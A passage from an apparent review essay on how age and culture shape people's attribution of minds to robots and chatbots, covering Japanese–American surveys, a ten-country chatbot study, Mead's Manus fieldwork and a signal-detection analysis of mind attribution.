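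| Exposure to robots and robot media | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.14 | −0.08 |

Moral care for robots was higher in Japan, with an effect size (d) of 0.54. This means that a randomly chosen Japanese participant would show more care than a randomly chosen participant from the other country about 65 per cent of the time. Yet the two countries did not reliably differ in animistic habits or in anthropomorphism, so greater animism of the kind measured here can't explain why Japanese participants cared more about robots.

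Animism could still matter if it affects people's attitudes to robots differently in the two countries. In Japan, people with more animistic habits cared more about robots, as the animist explanation predicts, but in the United States, people with more of these habits cared slightly less. Perhaps Japanese people extend their feelings about old clothes and keepsakes to robots, while Americans don't. But then something other than the habits themselves would determine whether people apply them to robots.

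The researchers also left out a group of questions about gods in nature because it was so closely tied to Shinto. This was a sensible way to avoid simply measuring Japanese religion, but it removed the part of animism that the explanation relies on most. Their results show that Japanese people are no more sentimental about their belongings than Americans, but don't show whether they are more likely to believe in spirits.

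Ikari and colleagues' own figures cast doubt on their claim that anthropocentrism is the main driver of the difference in moral care. Americans scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on anthropocentrism, and the link with care was −0.22 in the United States. Multiplying the two gives a difference in care of about 0.07, roughly a seventh of the 0.52 gap between the countries' averages. With the weaker Japanese link, the difference would be only 0.02.

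People with more anthropocentric views cared less about robots in both countries, but only slightly less in Japan. The manuscript's main text gives the link in Japan as 0.06 but describes it as negative. The appendix gives −0.06, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.10 to −0.02, so the main text is evidently missing a minus sign.

The analyses of these links could not have explained the gap between countries. They estimated that gap at almost zero, even though Japanese participants had clearly scored higher on moral care. This implies that the researchers had rescaled the scores within each country, which removes the gap. The analyses therefore show which participants care more than others from their own country.

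Moral care is also an indirect measure of mind attribution. A person may object to shooting at a robot because it is someone else's property, or because only an unpleasant person would enjoy it. Ikari and colleagues did not ask how wrong it would be to treat a human the same way, so Japanese participants may simply have been stricter about rudeness and violence. The researchers adjusted for how much concern people said they had for others, but this does not fully rule out that explanation. The Japanese participants reported less concern for other people than the Americans did, and still objected more to harming robots.

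### Different ideas of a spirit

Spatola and colleagues asked about spirits in the sea and the mountains, the kind of question that Ikari and colleagues left out, but changed "God" to "spirit" to suit people of any religion. East Asian participants agreed more than German and American participants, but the difference between the groups accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in answers, so the two groups overlapped heavily even on questions close to Shinto.

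The groups differed more in how these beliefs related to their views of the robot. Among Western participants, a model that included animism explained 13 per cent of the variation in how human the robot seemed, but only 4 per cent in their preference for mental descriptions of its behaviour. Among East Asian participants, it explained almost none of the variation in how human the robot seemed, but 12 per cent in their preference for mental descriptions.

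The link in East Asia between believing in spirits and describing robots in mental terms partly supports the animist explanation, but it doesn't show that the belief in spirits came first. People who readily see intentions everywhere might find both nature spirits and thinking robots easier to accept. Spatola and colleagues also asked about spirit and consciousness in a single question, so someone who thought a robot had a soul but felt nothing couldn't say so.

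Ikari and colleagues suggest that people in the two countries interpret questions about robots differently, as Spatola and colleagues had proposed. If animism makes robots seem more human to Americans, it may also make robots more unsettling, which could explain why Americans who were more animistic cared slightly less about them. This would fit the discomfort that Americans reported about the android Nadine. But seeing a robot as more human might equally make hurting it seem worse. Neither survey measured both how human a robot seemed to people and how much they cared about it.

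Some of these links may have arisen because some participants agreed with most statements, whatever they were about. Animism and anthropocentrism are supposed to be opposing views, but in Ikari's survey, people who scored higher on one tended to score slightly higher on the other, with correlations of 0.22 in the United States and 0.08 in Japan.

### Policy, fiction and exposure

Japanese people's ideas about robots may also come from sources other than religion. The main alternatives are publicity by government and industry, popular fiction, and direct experience of robots. Each leads us to expect something different.

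| Explanation | What we would expect |
|---|---|
| Animism | Japanese people attribute souls to many kinds of object, and those who do so most also attribute the most to robots |
| Government and industry | The difference mainly concerns robots, and appears more in what people say than in their quick reactions |
| Fiction | People who know many stories about friendly robots see robots differently, whatever their religion |
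| Exposure | People with more experience of robots see them differently, and countries differ because their people have different amounts or kinds of experience |

Ikari and colleagues cite Selma Šabanović and her co-authors, who argued in 2014 that official policy and planned messaging may have led Japan to see itself as a "robot nation". The government has promoted robots as a way to care for an ageing population. Gygi reports that Shinzo Abe pledged 2.39 billion yen in 2012 to develop robots for nursing care, and connects the pledge with Abe's opposition to immigration. Kureha cites research suggesting that government, industry and universities publicised the idea that Japan has a special robot culture.

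The idea that Japan's animist culture is ancient may be fairly recent. Gygi attributes the popular picture of Shinto as a peaceful religion of nature largely to Japanese intellectuals of the 1970s to 1990s, and points out that historians know very little about early Shinto. In the 1980s, Western writers portrayed the Japanese as mechanical and bound by rules, and used industrial robots as a metaphor for them. Thirty years later, Western writers portrayed the Japanese as friendly animists who welcome robots. Shinto can hardly have changed enough in that time to explain the difference.

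But a recent image can draw on an older attitude. Folk tales about tools with souls date back at least to the Muromachi period, which ended in the sixteenth century, so governments and companies could have advertised an attitude that already existed. Kubo found that Japanese roboticists had used animist images since the war, and those images would be more effective if their audience already knew them.

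Publicity would help explain why Japanese and Western adults have differed more on questionnaires than in sorting tests. But those comparisons were about liking and fear, and it isn't obvious that government publicity about helpful machines would lead anyone to think robots are conscious. Ikari and colleagues add that Japanese publicity can't explain why anthropocentric Americans care less about robots. That is true, but the publicity explanation only has to account for the difference between the countries.

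People can learn about robots' minds more directly from fiction, because stories describe what characters think and feel. Yam and colleagues contrast Astro Boy and Doraemon, a robot cat who lives with a family and helps their son, with the killer machine in *The Terminator*. This contrast explains friendliness toward robots better than it explains mind attribution. The Terminator plans and pursues a goal, so its viewers might well attribute agency to robots while disliking them.

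The best available figures don't support fiction as the explanation, at least in terms of how much people consume. Ikari and colleagues asked how often people watched or read about robots, touched them, and built or programmed them. The two countries scored almost the same on the combined measure, and in both, people with higher scores cared slightly less about robots. But the measure counted a friendly cartoon the same as a horror film, and combined both with time in a laboratory. The researchers also suspect that some Japanese participants didn't count Doraemon as a robot because he behaves so much like a person.

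Yam and colleagues think that animism may have encouraged the friendly stories. If so, fiction would be one way animism influences people who never think about Shinto, rather than an alternative explanation. An experiment could separate the two by giving randomly chosen people in both countries the same stories about robots. If the stories changed views equally in both countries, differences in fiction could produce a national difference without any effect of religion.

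Evidence on direct experience is mixed. Yam and colleagues cite a survey in which people who had interacted with AIBO had less negative attitudes to robots, but also note that experience can teach people about a machine's failures. In one comparison, Japanese people had seen more robots in the media than Europeans had, but had met fewer in person. Germany has many industrial robots, but experience with those would differ from living with a robot pet.

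Familiarity may even weaken behaviour that people take as a sign of animism. According to Gygi, many Japanese factories held ceremonies to consecrate their robots in the early 1980s, but stopped as the robots became more numerous. The workers' religious background presumably stayed much the same, but the robots were no longer a novelty. This fits Gygi's view that people treat robots as animate because of particular encounters, especially surprising ones, rather than a general belief about objects.

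Yam and colleagues acknowledge that most of their proposed explanations are untested. Researchers could compare them by asking the same people about robots and about objects that nobody has promoted as companions, such as sewing needles and old guitars. If animism is the explanation, Japanese people should attribute more to all of these, whereas publicity and robot fiction should produce a difference mainly for robots. Existing results are mixed. Castelo and Sarvary found large differences when they asked about robots' souls and consciousness, and Ikari and colleagues found none when they asked about belongings, nature, animals and machines together. But the surveys that Kureha cites found that Japanese people were more willing to attribute souls to objects in general.

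## Comparisons across many countries, and of children in different cultures

Comparing only Japanese and American adults can't show whether Japanese people are unusually ready to see minds in machines or Americans are unusually reluctant. Dreksler and colleagues cite three earlier studies that suggest a broader divide, in which people in Eastern countries such as China and Japan attribute more mind to machines than people in Western countries such as the United States, Germany and Italy. Studies that cover more of the world fit this divide less well.

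### One chatbot in ten countries

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, recruited 200 adults in the United States and 100 in each of nine other countries. Between August and October 2024, each participant chatted for four or five minutes with GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, about everyday subjects such as food. Participants knew it was a chatbot, and the researchers had instructed it not to claim human characteristics. Participants then rated it on ten five-point scales. The main scale ran from 1 (completely machine-like) to 5 (completely humanlike).

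The average rating was 3.98 in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 in Japan, the United States, Germany and South Korea. The researchers grouped the countries this way after seeing the scores, which tends to exaggerate a gap, but chance alone is very unlikely to produce one this large.

The four lower-scoring countries are all rich, so their people may have more experience with talking machines, but participants who used AI a lot rated the chatbot no differently from those who used it little. The quality of the chatbot's language can't fully explain the gap either, since Americans and Nigerians both chatted in English. Another possible explanation is that people in some countries choose the ends of a scale more readily. Ratings also rose with a country's cultural distance from the United States (a correlation of 0.52), but with only ten countries, a correlation that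 strong would arise by chance about one time in eight.

Ratings of how humanlike the chatbot was also rose with age until midlife and then fell, a pattern that studies of children might not lead us to expect. In the published estimates, ratings peaked in the late forties, roughly half a point above those of twenty-year-olds. Dreksler and colleagues, by contrast, cite studies in which younger adults anthropomorphised more than older ones. If the analysis did not separate the countries, part of the later fall could be due to older participants being more likely to come from countries like Japan and Germany.

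### What people meant by "conscious"

Three-quarters of participants gave the chatbot one of the two highest ratings for consciousness. The researchers also asked what made the chatbot seem human or not, and used another language model to sort the answers. The table compares the ratings with what people mentioned unprompted.

| Quality | Rated the chatbot this way (%) | Mentioned it unprompted (%) |
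|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | 90 | 8.8 |
| Empathetic | 78 | 5.5 |
| Conscious | 75 | Under 0.5 |

People most often wrote about the flow of the conversation (32 per cent), whether the chatbot understood their perspective (24 per cent) and how fast it replied (23 per cent). Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that an illusion of sentience does not drive anthropomorphism of chatbots, and that survey questions may prompt people to endorse traits they wouldn't otherwise think of.

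They may be right about the prompting, but the unprompted answers are weak evidence for it. The question asked for reasons, and people usually answer that with something they noticed rather than what they concluded from it. A participant could have concluded from the flow of the conversation that the chatbot was conscious, and still have mentioned only the flow. The sorting was also rough, since two researchers who labelled the same answers often disagreed.

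There are better reasons to doubt that three-quarters of these people believed the chatbot had experiences. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, also from 2024, the median American respondent put the chance that any AI system had subjective experience at 5 per cent. Those respondents received an explanation of the term, while participants in the chatbot study rated the single word "conscious" after a pleasant conversation. Some probably took it to mean attentive or responsive.

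### Making the chatbot more humanlike

In a second study, the researchers varied the design and sociability of the chatbot itself. They recruited 400 people in each of six countries and gave each person one of four versions. The more humanlike design had a human emoji, a name such as Alex, an informal style and a varying response time, while the other had a robot emoji and replied quickly and neutrally. To vary sociability, the researchers made the chatbot either warm and curious about the user or factual and focused on the task.

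People rated the version with both humanlike features 0.39 points more humanlike than the version with neither, and each feature alone added about 0.2 points. But neither feature reliably changed how conscious, intelligent or competent people thought the chatbot was. People apparently judge how human a chatbot seems separately from whether it is conscious, at least when they know they are talking to a machine. However, even the plainest version ran on GPT-4o and conversed fluently, so if people infer consciousness from fluent conversation, a name and an emoji could add little.

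The combined version reliably raised humanlike ratings in Brazil, Germany and the United States but not in Egypt, India or Japan. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues take this as support for variation between countries, but the evidence isn't strong. With about 100 people per version in each country, the study had a nearly four in ten chance of missing an effect of average size. Even if the design had worked equally well everywhere, we would expect a reliable result in only about four of the six countries.

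The same problem affects a result from Japan. The researchers compared three versions with the plain one on six outcomes in six countries, which makes 108 comparisons, and about five of those would look reliable by chance. They describe the country results as exploratory. Japanese participants who used the version with the humanlike design but no added warmth trusted it less than the plain one, were less inclined to use it again and less likely to see it as a potential friend. This result would be surprising, because Castelo and Sarvary found that human likeness puts Japanese people off robots less than it does Americans. The researchers suggest that people familiar with humanlike machines may be quicker to notice inauthenticity.

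### Two findings about East Asia

In *Cultural Variation in Attitudes Toward Social Chatbots*, described earlier, Folk, Wu and Heine (2025) found that Japanese and Chinese adults anthropomorphised technology more than Americans did. In the ten-country study, however, Japan and South Korea were in the same low-scoring group as the United States. At least three reasons could explain the difference.

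PsyPost's *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners* points out that Folk's participants responded to hypothetical scenarios rather than talking to a chatbot. People who have to imagine a chatbot must rely on ideas about machines that are common in their culture, while those who have just used one can judge its replies. A real conversation might therefore shrink the difference between Japanese and American answers. But it can't remove cultural differences altogether, since Nigerians and Americans who talked to the same chatbot still rated it differently.

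The questions also differed. Folk and colleagues asked eight questions about technology in general, while the two groups of countries in Schimmelpfennig's study are based on answers to a single question about whether one chatbot seemed human. Spatola and colleagues distinguish between rating a robot on a scale from robot to human and attributing mental capacities to it. If Japanese people can attribute a mind to a machine without finding it human, a question about human likeness will miss part of what they attribute. This idea fits a study cited in *Culture and anthropomorphism towards robots in middle school students* (Roselli, Lapomarda and colleagues, 2026), in which Australians who interacted with a Japanese robot in female form found it more humanlike than Japanese people did.

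The third reason is that the samples are small. With 100 Japanese and 200 American participants, the margin of error for the difference between their averages is about 0.3 points on the five-point scale. People in Japan could score modestly higher than Americans without the study detecting it, and both countries would still score well below Nigeria or Brazil.

The questions seem the most likely explanation. Anyone can check this by comparing Japanese and American ratings for "conscious" and "humanlike" in the data that Schimmelpfennig and colleagues have published. If Japan leads on the first but not the second, the two studies agree. Even then, the high ratings in Mexico and Brazil and the low ones in South Korea would be hard to reconcile with a simple divide between East and West. Data from China might have helped settle this, but the researchers had to leave the country out because participants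 there could not access the model.

### Mind and body in five countries

Comparing how much mind people in different countries attribute to a machine assumes that they divide up mental life in a similar way. Kara Weisman, whose American research had sorted mental capacities into body, heart and mind, tested this assumption in 2021 with a team of anthropologists and psychologists. They questioned 711 adults and 693 children aged 6 to 12 in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu. Sloat reports in *The psychological concept that may change how you process your emotions* that they approached adults in public places such as bus stations and found most of the children through primary schools.

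The questions were simple, such as whether beetles get hungry, remember things or feel love. UMass Amherst reports that people answered them about a wide range of things, including a rock, a cell phone, a child and a ghost. The researchers then used factor analysis to find groups of answers that rise and fall together.

In all five countries, among both adults and children, thinking and remembering formed a separate group from bodily sensations such as hunger and pain. The grouping of emotions varied more. In the United States, Thailand and China, emotions formed a third group. Adults in Ghana tended to group love and pride with thinking. In Vanuatu, pride went with bodily sensations and happiness with thinking.

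These results don't show whether Ghanaians attribute more to a machine than Thais do, because two people can group capacities in the same way while one attributes far more of them to a cell phone. But if people everywhere separate thinking from bodily feeling, that helps explain why participants in research on robots can easily credit a machine with memory and planning while denying it pain, as American adults did with Drew. The results also suggest that disagreements about machines' emotions could take different forms. A Ghanaian who thinks that a robot can reason might naturally add that it can be proud, while someone in Vanuatu might say that pride requires a body. Researchers could test this by asking the same questions about one robot in both countries.

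*Intuitive dualism and afterlife beliefs*, a study of people's views about what happens to the mind after death, reports that in every culture tested, most answers did not treat the mind as outliving the body. People can therefore split mind from body, putting thinking and pain in different groups, without believing that a mind can exist apart from a living body.

The number of groups is also open to question. Malle (2021) called the study compelling evidence that some ideas about the mind are shared across cultures, but warned against treating its three groups as definitive. Factor analysis can only group the capacities that researchers ask about, and this study asked about 23. Unfamiliar questionnaires can also blur the groups. *The Minds of God(s) and Humans* found that capacities went together less strongly in Fiji than in North America. This could mean that Fijians think of the mind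 differently, or that fewer of them were used to rating scales. The same doubt applies to the missing third group in Ghana and Vanuatu, although it is less serious there because the questions about beetles were simple.

Children resembled the adults around them most in separating thinking from bodily sensation, and least in how they grouped emotions. The researchers suggest that children may be predisposed to make the first distinction but must learn from their society what emotions are and why they matter. The results fit this explanation, but the youngest children were six, which is old enough to have learned the first distinction too.

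### Children on Manus

Piaget thought that young children everywhere go through a stage of believing that objects are alive or aware. The American anthropologist Margaret Mead tested this in 1928 and 1929 on Manus, an island north of New Guinea, and published her results in 1932. She spent about six months in Peri, a village of 210 people, and studied 41 children aged roughly two to twelve. Dubovskaya and Meshcheryakov (2013) retell her study in detail in *Феномен детского анимизма в исследованиях Маргарет Мид* ("The phenomenon of childhood animism in Margaret Mead's research").

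The adults of Peri believed that the spirits of the dead lived among them. If a stone fell near a man, he would usually mutter that it was a spirit, and if a knife went missing and nobody had stolen it, they believed a spirit had taken it. We might expect the children to show a great deal of animism, whether it came from cultural tradition or from immaturity.

Mead watched the children in everyday life, collected about 32,000 of their drawings, showed them inkblots and tried to provoke animistic answers. She counted only what she called spontaneous animism. A child who talked to a spirit for his own purposes would have counted, but one who repeated gossip about two spirits marrying did not, because the gossip came from adults.

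Several of her tests involved machines or moving objects:

- **Drifting canoe:** Mead suggested that a canoe was bad because it had floated away. The children disagreed and blamed whoever had failed to fasten it.
- **Glass chimes:** She hung up wind chimes and hinted that they worked like a local magic charm. The children explained that the wind moved the paper, which shook the strings and knocked the glass together.
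- **Dancing doll:** Some of the youngest copied the movements of a paper doll on strings. Older children wanted to pull the strings themselves.
- **Typewriter:** Children of about five or six worked out that pressing a key made a metal arm strike the ribbon and leave a mark.

Mead recorded no case of a child treating the sun, moon, wind or stars as a person. Almost none of the children's drawings showed spirits, and the spirits that did appear had no special features. The children also ignored some adult beliefs. Adults feared that a person whose reflection appeared in fresh water could lose part of their soul, but children liked to lean over the side of a canoe and look at their reflections. *Manus*, a page from an exhibition about Mead, notes that children sometimes called an inkblot they couldn't identify a *tchinal*, a land devil that adults used to threaten them, though most of the children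 did not believe in it.

Mead concluded that immaturity could not explain animism, since the children of Manus were less animistic than their parents. She considered two other explanations. People everywhere might tend towards both animistic and practical thinking, with education suppressing one of them. Or animism might begin as a peculiarity of certain people and survive in language and institutions, from which children learn it. She seems to have preferred the second explanation, but thought that a study of one society could establish only that immaturity was not the cause.

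Mead pointed to three features of life on Manus. The language had few metaphors and a single pronoun for "he", "she" and "it", so it did not lead children to talk about ships or the moon as people. Adults taught small children to swim, handle canoes and take responsibility for their mistakes, which directed their attention to physical causes. Adults also told children no stories and taught them about religion only around puberty or later. She thought American children grew up in the opposite conditions, with talking animals in their books and machines around them that were too complicated to understand.

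Mead's questions were a demanding test in one respect, because she deliberately suggested animistic answers, which Piaget had worried about doing, and the children rejected them. But she didn't ask them Piaget's questions, such as whether the sun knows where it is going. A child can blame a boy for a badly tied canoe and still think that the sun knows its way. Mead also counted talking to a dog about its feelings as animism, because people on Manus never did so, and she found no cases of this either. The children can hardly have thought that dogs felt nothing. They may have been reluctant to talk about the minds of anything that wasn't human, and in that case we can infer less about their beliefs from their silence about the wind.

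Dubovskaya and Meshcheryakov quote a history of cross-cultural psychology by Gustav Jahoda and Bernd Krewer, who wrote that later studies inspired by Piaget generally did not support Mead's conclusions. Their examples were Wayne Dennis's study of Zuni and Hopi children in the United States, published in 1943, and Jahoda's own 1958 study in Ghana. Dubovskaya and Meshcheryakov think that psychologists have been too quick to treat Manus as an exception. Even one exception would show that children needn't go through an animistic stage. But the later studies used Piaget's approach and Mead did not, which may partly explain the disagreement.

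### Japanese and Italian five-year-olds

If Japanese adults learned to attribute more of a mind to machines than Western adults do, young children in Japan and the West should be more alike than their parents. *Cross-cultural moral judgments and emotions in preschoolers* (Manzi, Peretti and colleagues, 2025) compared five-year-olds in Japan and Italy, who are young enough to help test this, though the questions were about wrongdoing rather than directly about minds. The children watched videos in which either a child or a robot stole something or refused to share. They judged the act, said how the wrongdoer felt and said how they would feel if they had done it themselves.

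The researchers adapted these stories from the "happy victimiser" task, named after a common answer among young children. These children know that stealing is wrong but say that the thief feels happy because he got what he wanted.

In both countries, children's answers about the robot did not reliably differ from their answers about the child, but culture affected both. Italian children attributed fewer negative emotions to the wrongdoer than Japanese children did, especially when the wrongdoer wouldn't share. The gap narrowed when children imagined themselves in the wrongdoer's place. Japanese children may have heard more about how people ought to feel after being selfish, and may have applied this to anyone in the story.

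These results give no sign that Japanese five-year-olds treat robots as a special case. They credited robots with more guilt or sadness, but they credited a human wrongdoer with more as well. A researcher who had shown only the robot videos might have concluded that the difference was specific to robots. Surveys of adults that ask only about robots can lead to the same mistake.

But the results don't establish that children in both countries think robots have feelings. The robot played a thief in the videos, so the children may have been describing the character rather than the machine. The lack of a difference between the robot and the child may also be because the task was too simple to reveal one.

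### Few studies combine age and culture

One study that compares both age groups and cultures is about animals. For *Children and adults across 15 countries believe in human uniqueness of mind*, Neldner, Maurits and colleagues (2026) interviewed 1,025 children and adolescents aged 4 to 17 and 190 adults in 33 communities. They asked whether animals have thoughts and feelings, and whether these are like human ones.

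Older children were more likely than younger ones to say that animals have thoughts and feelings, with fairly clear evidence of this in 29 of the 33 communities. The researchers had expected children to attribute thoughts to animals less often as they grew older. With robots, American children do become more sceptical with age. A general decline in willingness to attribute minds therefore can't explain this scepticism, unless something else makes older children more likely to attribute minds to animals.

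The youngest children also differed most between communities. The researchers estimated that a four-year-old's chance of saying that animals have feelings ranged from 18 per cent in a rural community in the Republic of the Congo to 99 per cent in one in Colombia. For adults, the estimate was at least 94 per cent in every community. We might have expected children to start out alike and grow apart as they absorbed local beliefs. However, some four-year-olds may not have understood the question. Adults also probably differ more than the estimates suggest, because the researchers interviewed at most about ten in each community and their statistical model pulled the results for such small groups towards the overall average.

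Children and adults largely agreed from the start that animals' thoughts are different from human ones, and this was the most common answer among children in almost every community. The children were much more willing to say that animals' feelings are like ours.

Learning could make people in different countries agree about animals but disagree about robots. Dogs and goats behave similarly everywhere, so experience with them should lead people to similar conclusions, but what people see and hear of robots varies widely between countries. The studies in the table can't show whether this happens, because most of them leave out machines, children or adults.

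| Study | Participants | Places | What they judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mead (1932) | Children aged about 2 to 12 | Manus | Everyday objects, toys, a typewriter |
| Weisman's team (2021) | Children aged 6 to 12 and adults | Five countries | Many things, including a cell phone |
| Manzi and colleagues (2025) | Five-year-olds | Japan and Italy | A child and a robot in a story |
| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2025) | Adults | Ten countries | A chatbot |
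| Neldner and colleagues (2026) | Children aged 4 to 17 and adults | 15 countries | Animals |

Only Weisman's team compared both ages and countries using a list that included a machine, in this case a phone. They studied how people group mental capacities, rather than how much mental capacity people attribute to the phone. Roselli and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Stanja and others, which found that research on how children see the minds of robots and chatbots is weighted heavily towards Western countries.

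A better study would show the same robot to young children, older children and adults in at least two countries. Suppose Japanese adults rated its feelings at 3 out of 10 and American adults at 1. If five-year-olds in both countries rated them at 5, the difference between the adults must have arisen later, and learning would be the natural explanation. If Japanese five-year-olds already gave ratings 2 points higher than American five-year-olds, researchers would have to look at what happens before the age of five, or at whether the question means the same thing in both languages. They would also need to ask about a person and a toy, to find out whether any difference was specific to robots.

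Roselli and colleagues object to using countries to represent cultures, because people in the same country can have very different values. They gave 85 middle-school students questionnaires about their cultural values, then tested how quickly the students linked robots with human traits and how often they included a robot in a computer ball-throwing game. Some values were related to how the students treated robots, but the relationships differed between the two tasks. Because the study tested several values with only 85 students, some of these links may be due to chance. The approach could still help explain differences between countries by showing whether students with the same values respond to robots in the same way wherever they live.

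## What the variation shows about the capacity

Young children credit robots with more feeling than adults do. Fourteen remarks from an experimenter changed what Dutch children said about Nao, and Japanese adults rate robots higher for consciousness than Americans do. Reinecke and colleagues took the disagreement between children and adults as a sign that people learn such beliefs and can change them. A fuller version of this reasoning, the argument from malleability, has four steps:

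1. People's judgments about the minds of machines vary with age, teaching and culture.
2. If these judgments came from a fixed tracker, they would not vary in this way.
3. So people learn the capacity to attribute minds.
4. People can recalibrate what they have learned, making it more accurate.

If people see too many minds in machines, or too few, education could correct this. But some steps in the argument for this conclusion are better supported than others.

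Step 1 is true, at least of considered answers. The Dutch experiment is the best evidence, because the researchers chose at random which children heard the remarks. Comparisons between ages can't separate the effects of growing up from those of belonging to a different generation, and comparisons between countries partly reflect how people use rating scales. Neither problem is likely to explain all the differences.

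Step 2 depends more on whether people's fast responses to the same cues vary, and there is much less evidence that they do. Corkum and Moore had some success in training babies to follow a turning head. The sorting tests given to Japanese and Western adults measured liking and fear rather than mind attribution. *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets* (Heyes, 2019) describes a more relevant experiment, on imitation. Adults usually imitate other people's movements but not a robot's. Press and colleagues briefly trained participants by pairing a robot's movements with similar movements by the participants. Afterwards, the participants imitated the robot as much as they imitated people.

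The training changed the people and not the robot, which is hard to explain with the fixed-tracker hypothesis. However, someone can copy a movement without thinking that whatever made it has a mind. A better test would track infants' responses to a robot's gaze over several sessions, as Manzi and colleagues proposed.

### A fixed detector with a movable threshold

Evolution might have given everyone the same detector for minds, while age and culture affect only how much evidence people need before they attribute a mind to something. Similarly, two identical smoke alarms will behave differently if one is near a toaster and has been set to go off only in thick smoke.

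Signal detection theory separates these two things. It requires two rates. The hit rate is the percentage of things with minds that a person says have minds. The false-alarm rate is the percentage of things without minds that the person says have minds. A function called z then converts each rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50 per cent becomes 0, 84.1 per cent becomes 1, 97.7 per cent becomes 2 and 15.9 per cent becomes −1. Two formulas use these values:

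- d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)
- c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The measure d′ is how well someone can tell things with minds from things without them, and is 0 for someone who is guessing. The measure c is the person's threshold for saying that something has a mind. It is 0 for someone with no leaning either way and negative for someone who says yes readily.

Suppose that two groups judge the same 200 things, that exactly half of these have minds, and that somebody knows which half.

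| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| False alarms | 15.9% | 50% |
| d′ | 1 − (−1) = 2 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| c | −½[1 + (−1)] = 0 | −½[2 + 0] = −1 |
| Things said to have minds, out of 200 | 100 | 148 |

In a survey, group B would attribute minds to nearly 50% more things than group A. But the two groups are equally good at telling which things have minds, and differ only in how much evidence they need before attributing one. This kind of variation is compatible with a fixed detector, so step 2 is false as it stands.

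The example also shows that whether a change in threshold improves accuracy, and so counts as recalibration, depends on how common minds are. Group A judges 84 per cent of the 200 things correctly and group B 74 per cent, so group B would be more accurate if it were more sceptical. But if 180 of the 200 things had minds, group A would still judge 84 per cent of the 200 correctly, while group B would judge 93 per cent correctly.

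The best threshold also depends on which mistakes matter more. If there are equal numbers of things with and without minds, and we make the usual assumption of two bell curves of equal width, group B's threshold would suit people who thought overlooking a mind was about 7.4 times as bad as imagining one. Barrett's example of the bush and the predator supports a low threshold like this, but gives no reason to think the detector is good at telling bushes from predators.

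### How much a threshold can explain

Reinecke and colleagues found that children's attribution of hunger and fear to robots declined faster with age than their attribution of self-control. An equal rise in the threshold for all capacities could produce this difference. If the threshold rose by one standard deviation, the share of children attributing a capacity to robots would fall from 97.7 to 84.1 per cent for a capacity that nearly all had attributed, but from 50 to 15.9 per cent for one that half had attributed.

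A change in a general threshold for attributing minds can't by itself explain the differences between age groups, because it would shift every answer in the same direction. American children become more sceptical about robots as they grow up, but the older children whom Neldner and colleagues interviewed were more willing than younger ones to say that animals think and feel. Italian preschoolers ignored a robot's gaze when judging what it liked, while adults took it into account.

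A defender of the fixed tracker could reply that people have a separate threshold for each kind of thing, which would fit all these results. But evolution can't have supplied a threshold for robots, so people must set it according to what they find out or hear about robots. The fixed-tracker hypothesis would then cover only cue detection, and its supporters would have to accept that people learn their judgments about each kind of thing.

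### Why nobody can calculate the rates for machines

To use the two formulas, researchers need to know which things have minds. In Kahn's study, 60 per cent of the children said that Robovie had feelings. That figure was their hit rate if Robovie did have feelings and their false-alarm rate if it didn't. Each formula requires both rates, but a single robot can supply only one.

Asking about more machines doesn't solve the problem. Suppose people say that about 40 per cent of a large set of machines have minds. The survey result would be the same if exactly those machines had minds, making every answer right, or if only the other 60 per cent did, making every answer wrong. It would also be the same if no machine had a mind, in which case the false-alarm rate would be 40 per cent and there would be no hit rate to calculate.

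Researchers could instead calculate d′ from judgments about people and rocks, which the preschoolers in Gelman's study almost never got wrong. But people differ from rocks in movement, gaze, speech and body all at once, so a high score would be weak evidence of how someone will judge a machine that speaks fluently and has no body.

Researchers can calculate d′ and c for abilities they can check. For example, they could show children twenty devices, half of which store what people say to them, and ask which ones will remember a conversation. A lesson that taught the children to tell the devices apart would raise d′, while one that only taught them to say no more often would raise only c. The Dutch experiment can't distinguish these outcomes, because the children answered questions about a single robot.

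### Whether people learn to read minds

Step 3 is an inference from judgments about machines to the capacity behind them, but the judgments and the capacity can have different origins. People learn which mushrooms are poisonous, and their beliefs vary by region, but that doesn't show that they learn to see mushrooms. A lack of variation doesn't show that knowledge is innate either, since people everywhere learn that fire burns. To find out whether people learn to attribute minds, we need evidence about mindreading itself, which many psychologists call theory of mind.

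In 2014, Cecilia Heyes and Chris Frith compared learning to read minds with learning to read print, an idea Heyes developed in her 2018 book *Cognitive Gadgets*. A cognitive gadget is a specialised mental mechanism that people acquire through social interaction rather than through genes that evolved for the purpose. Reading is the clearest case, because writing is only 5,000 to 6,000 years old, too recent for people to have evolved a mechanism for reading it. Yet readers have brain areas specialised for print, and dyslexia, a reading disorder, is heritable. Similar facts about mindreading, including the heritability of autism, therefore don't settle whether it is innate, though psychologists had used them as evidence that it is.

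Heyes's positive evidence includes a study in which five-year-old identical twins were no more alike in their mindreading ability than non-identical twins, although identical twins share more of their genes. This suggests that genes have little to do with why some five-year-olds are better at mindreading than others, but genes could still help explain why five-year-olds can do it at all. Similarly, people have two legs because of their genes, even though most differences in how many legs people have are due to accidents.

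Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas provided more direct evidence of how the ability develops by testing two groups of deaf people who had learned Nicaraguan Sign Language. The first group learned the language when it had very few signs for mental states, and the second learned it later, when it had more. Heyes reports that the first group was less likely to pass a false-belief test, despite being ten years older. If people came to understand false beliefs by examining their own thoughts, or by watching others and testing guesses about them, the ten extra years should have helped. Heyes concludes that the ability's development depends on conversation about the mind.

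This is good evidence that language helps people understand false beliefs, though the two groups' languages may have differed in more than their signs for mental states. The first group may still have attributed minds to people, since someone can fail a false-belief test and still know that her neighbour is angry or wants to leave.

### The charge of circularity

Strickland and Jacob, in *Why reading minds is not like reading words*, object that mindreading can't depend on cultural learning because cultural learning depends on mindreading. They argue that a pupil must already be able to attribute intentions to learn from a teacher, because she has to recognise that the teacher means to tell her something. They also point out that many societies have had no writing, but nobody has found one whose healthy adults can't ascribe beliefs, intentions and desires.

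The anthropologist Dan Sperber, commenting on their essay, added that nobody has explained how teaching could give the concept of belief to a creature that lacks it. He compared this to teaching an animal that sees in black and white to see colours.

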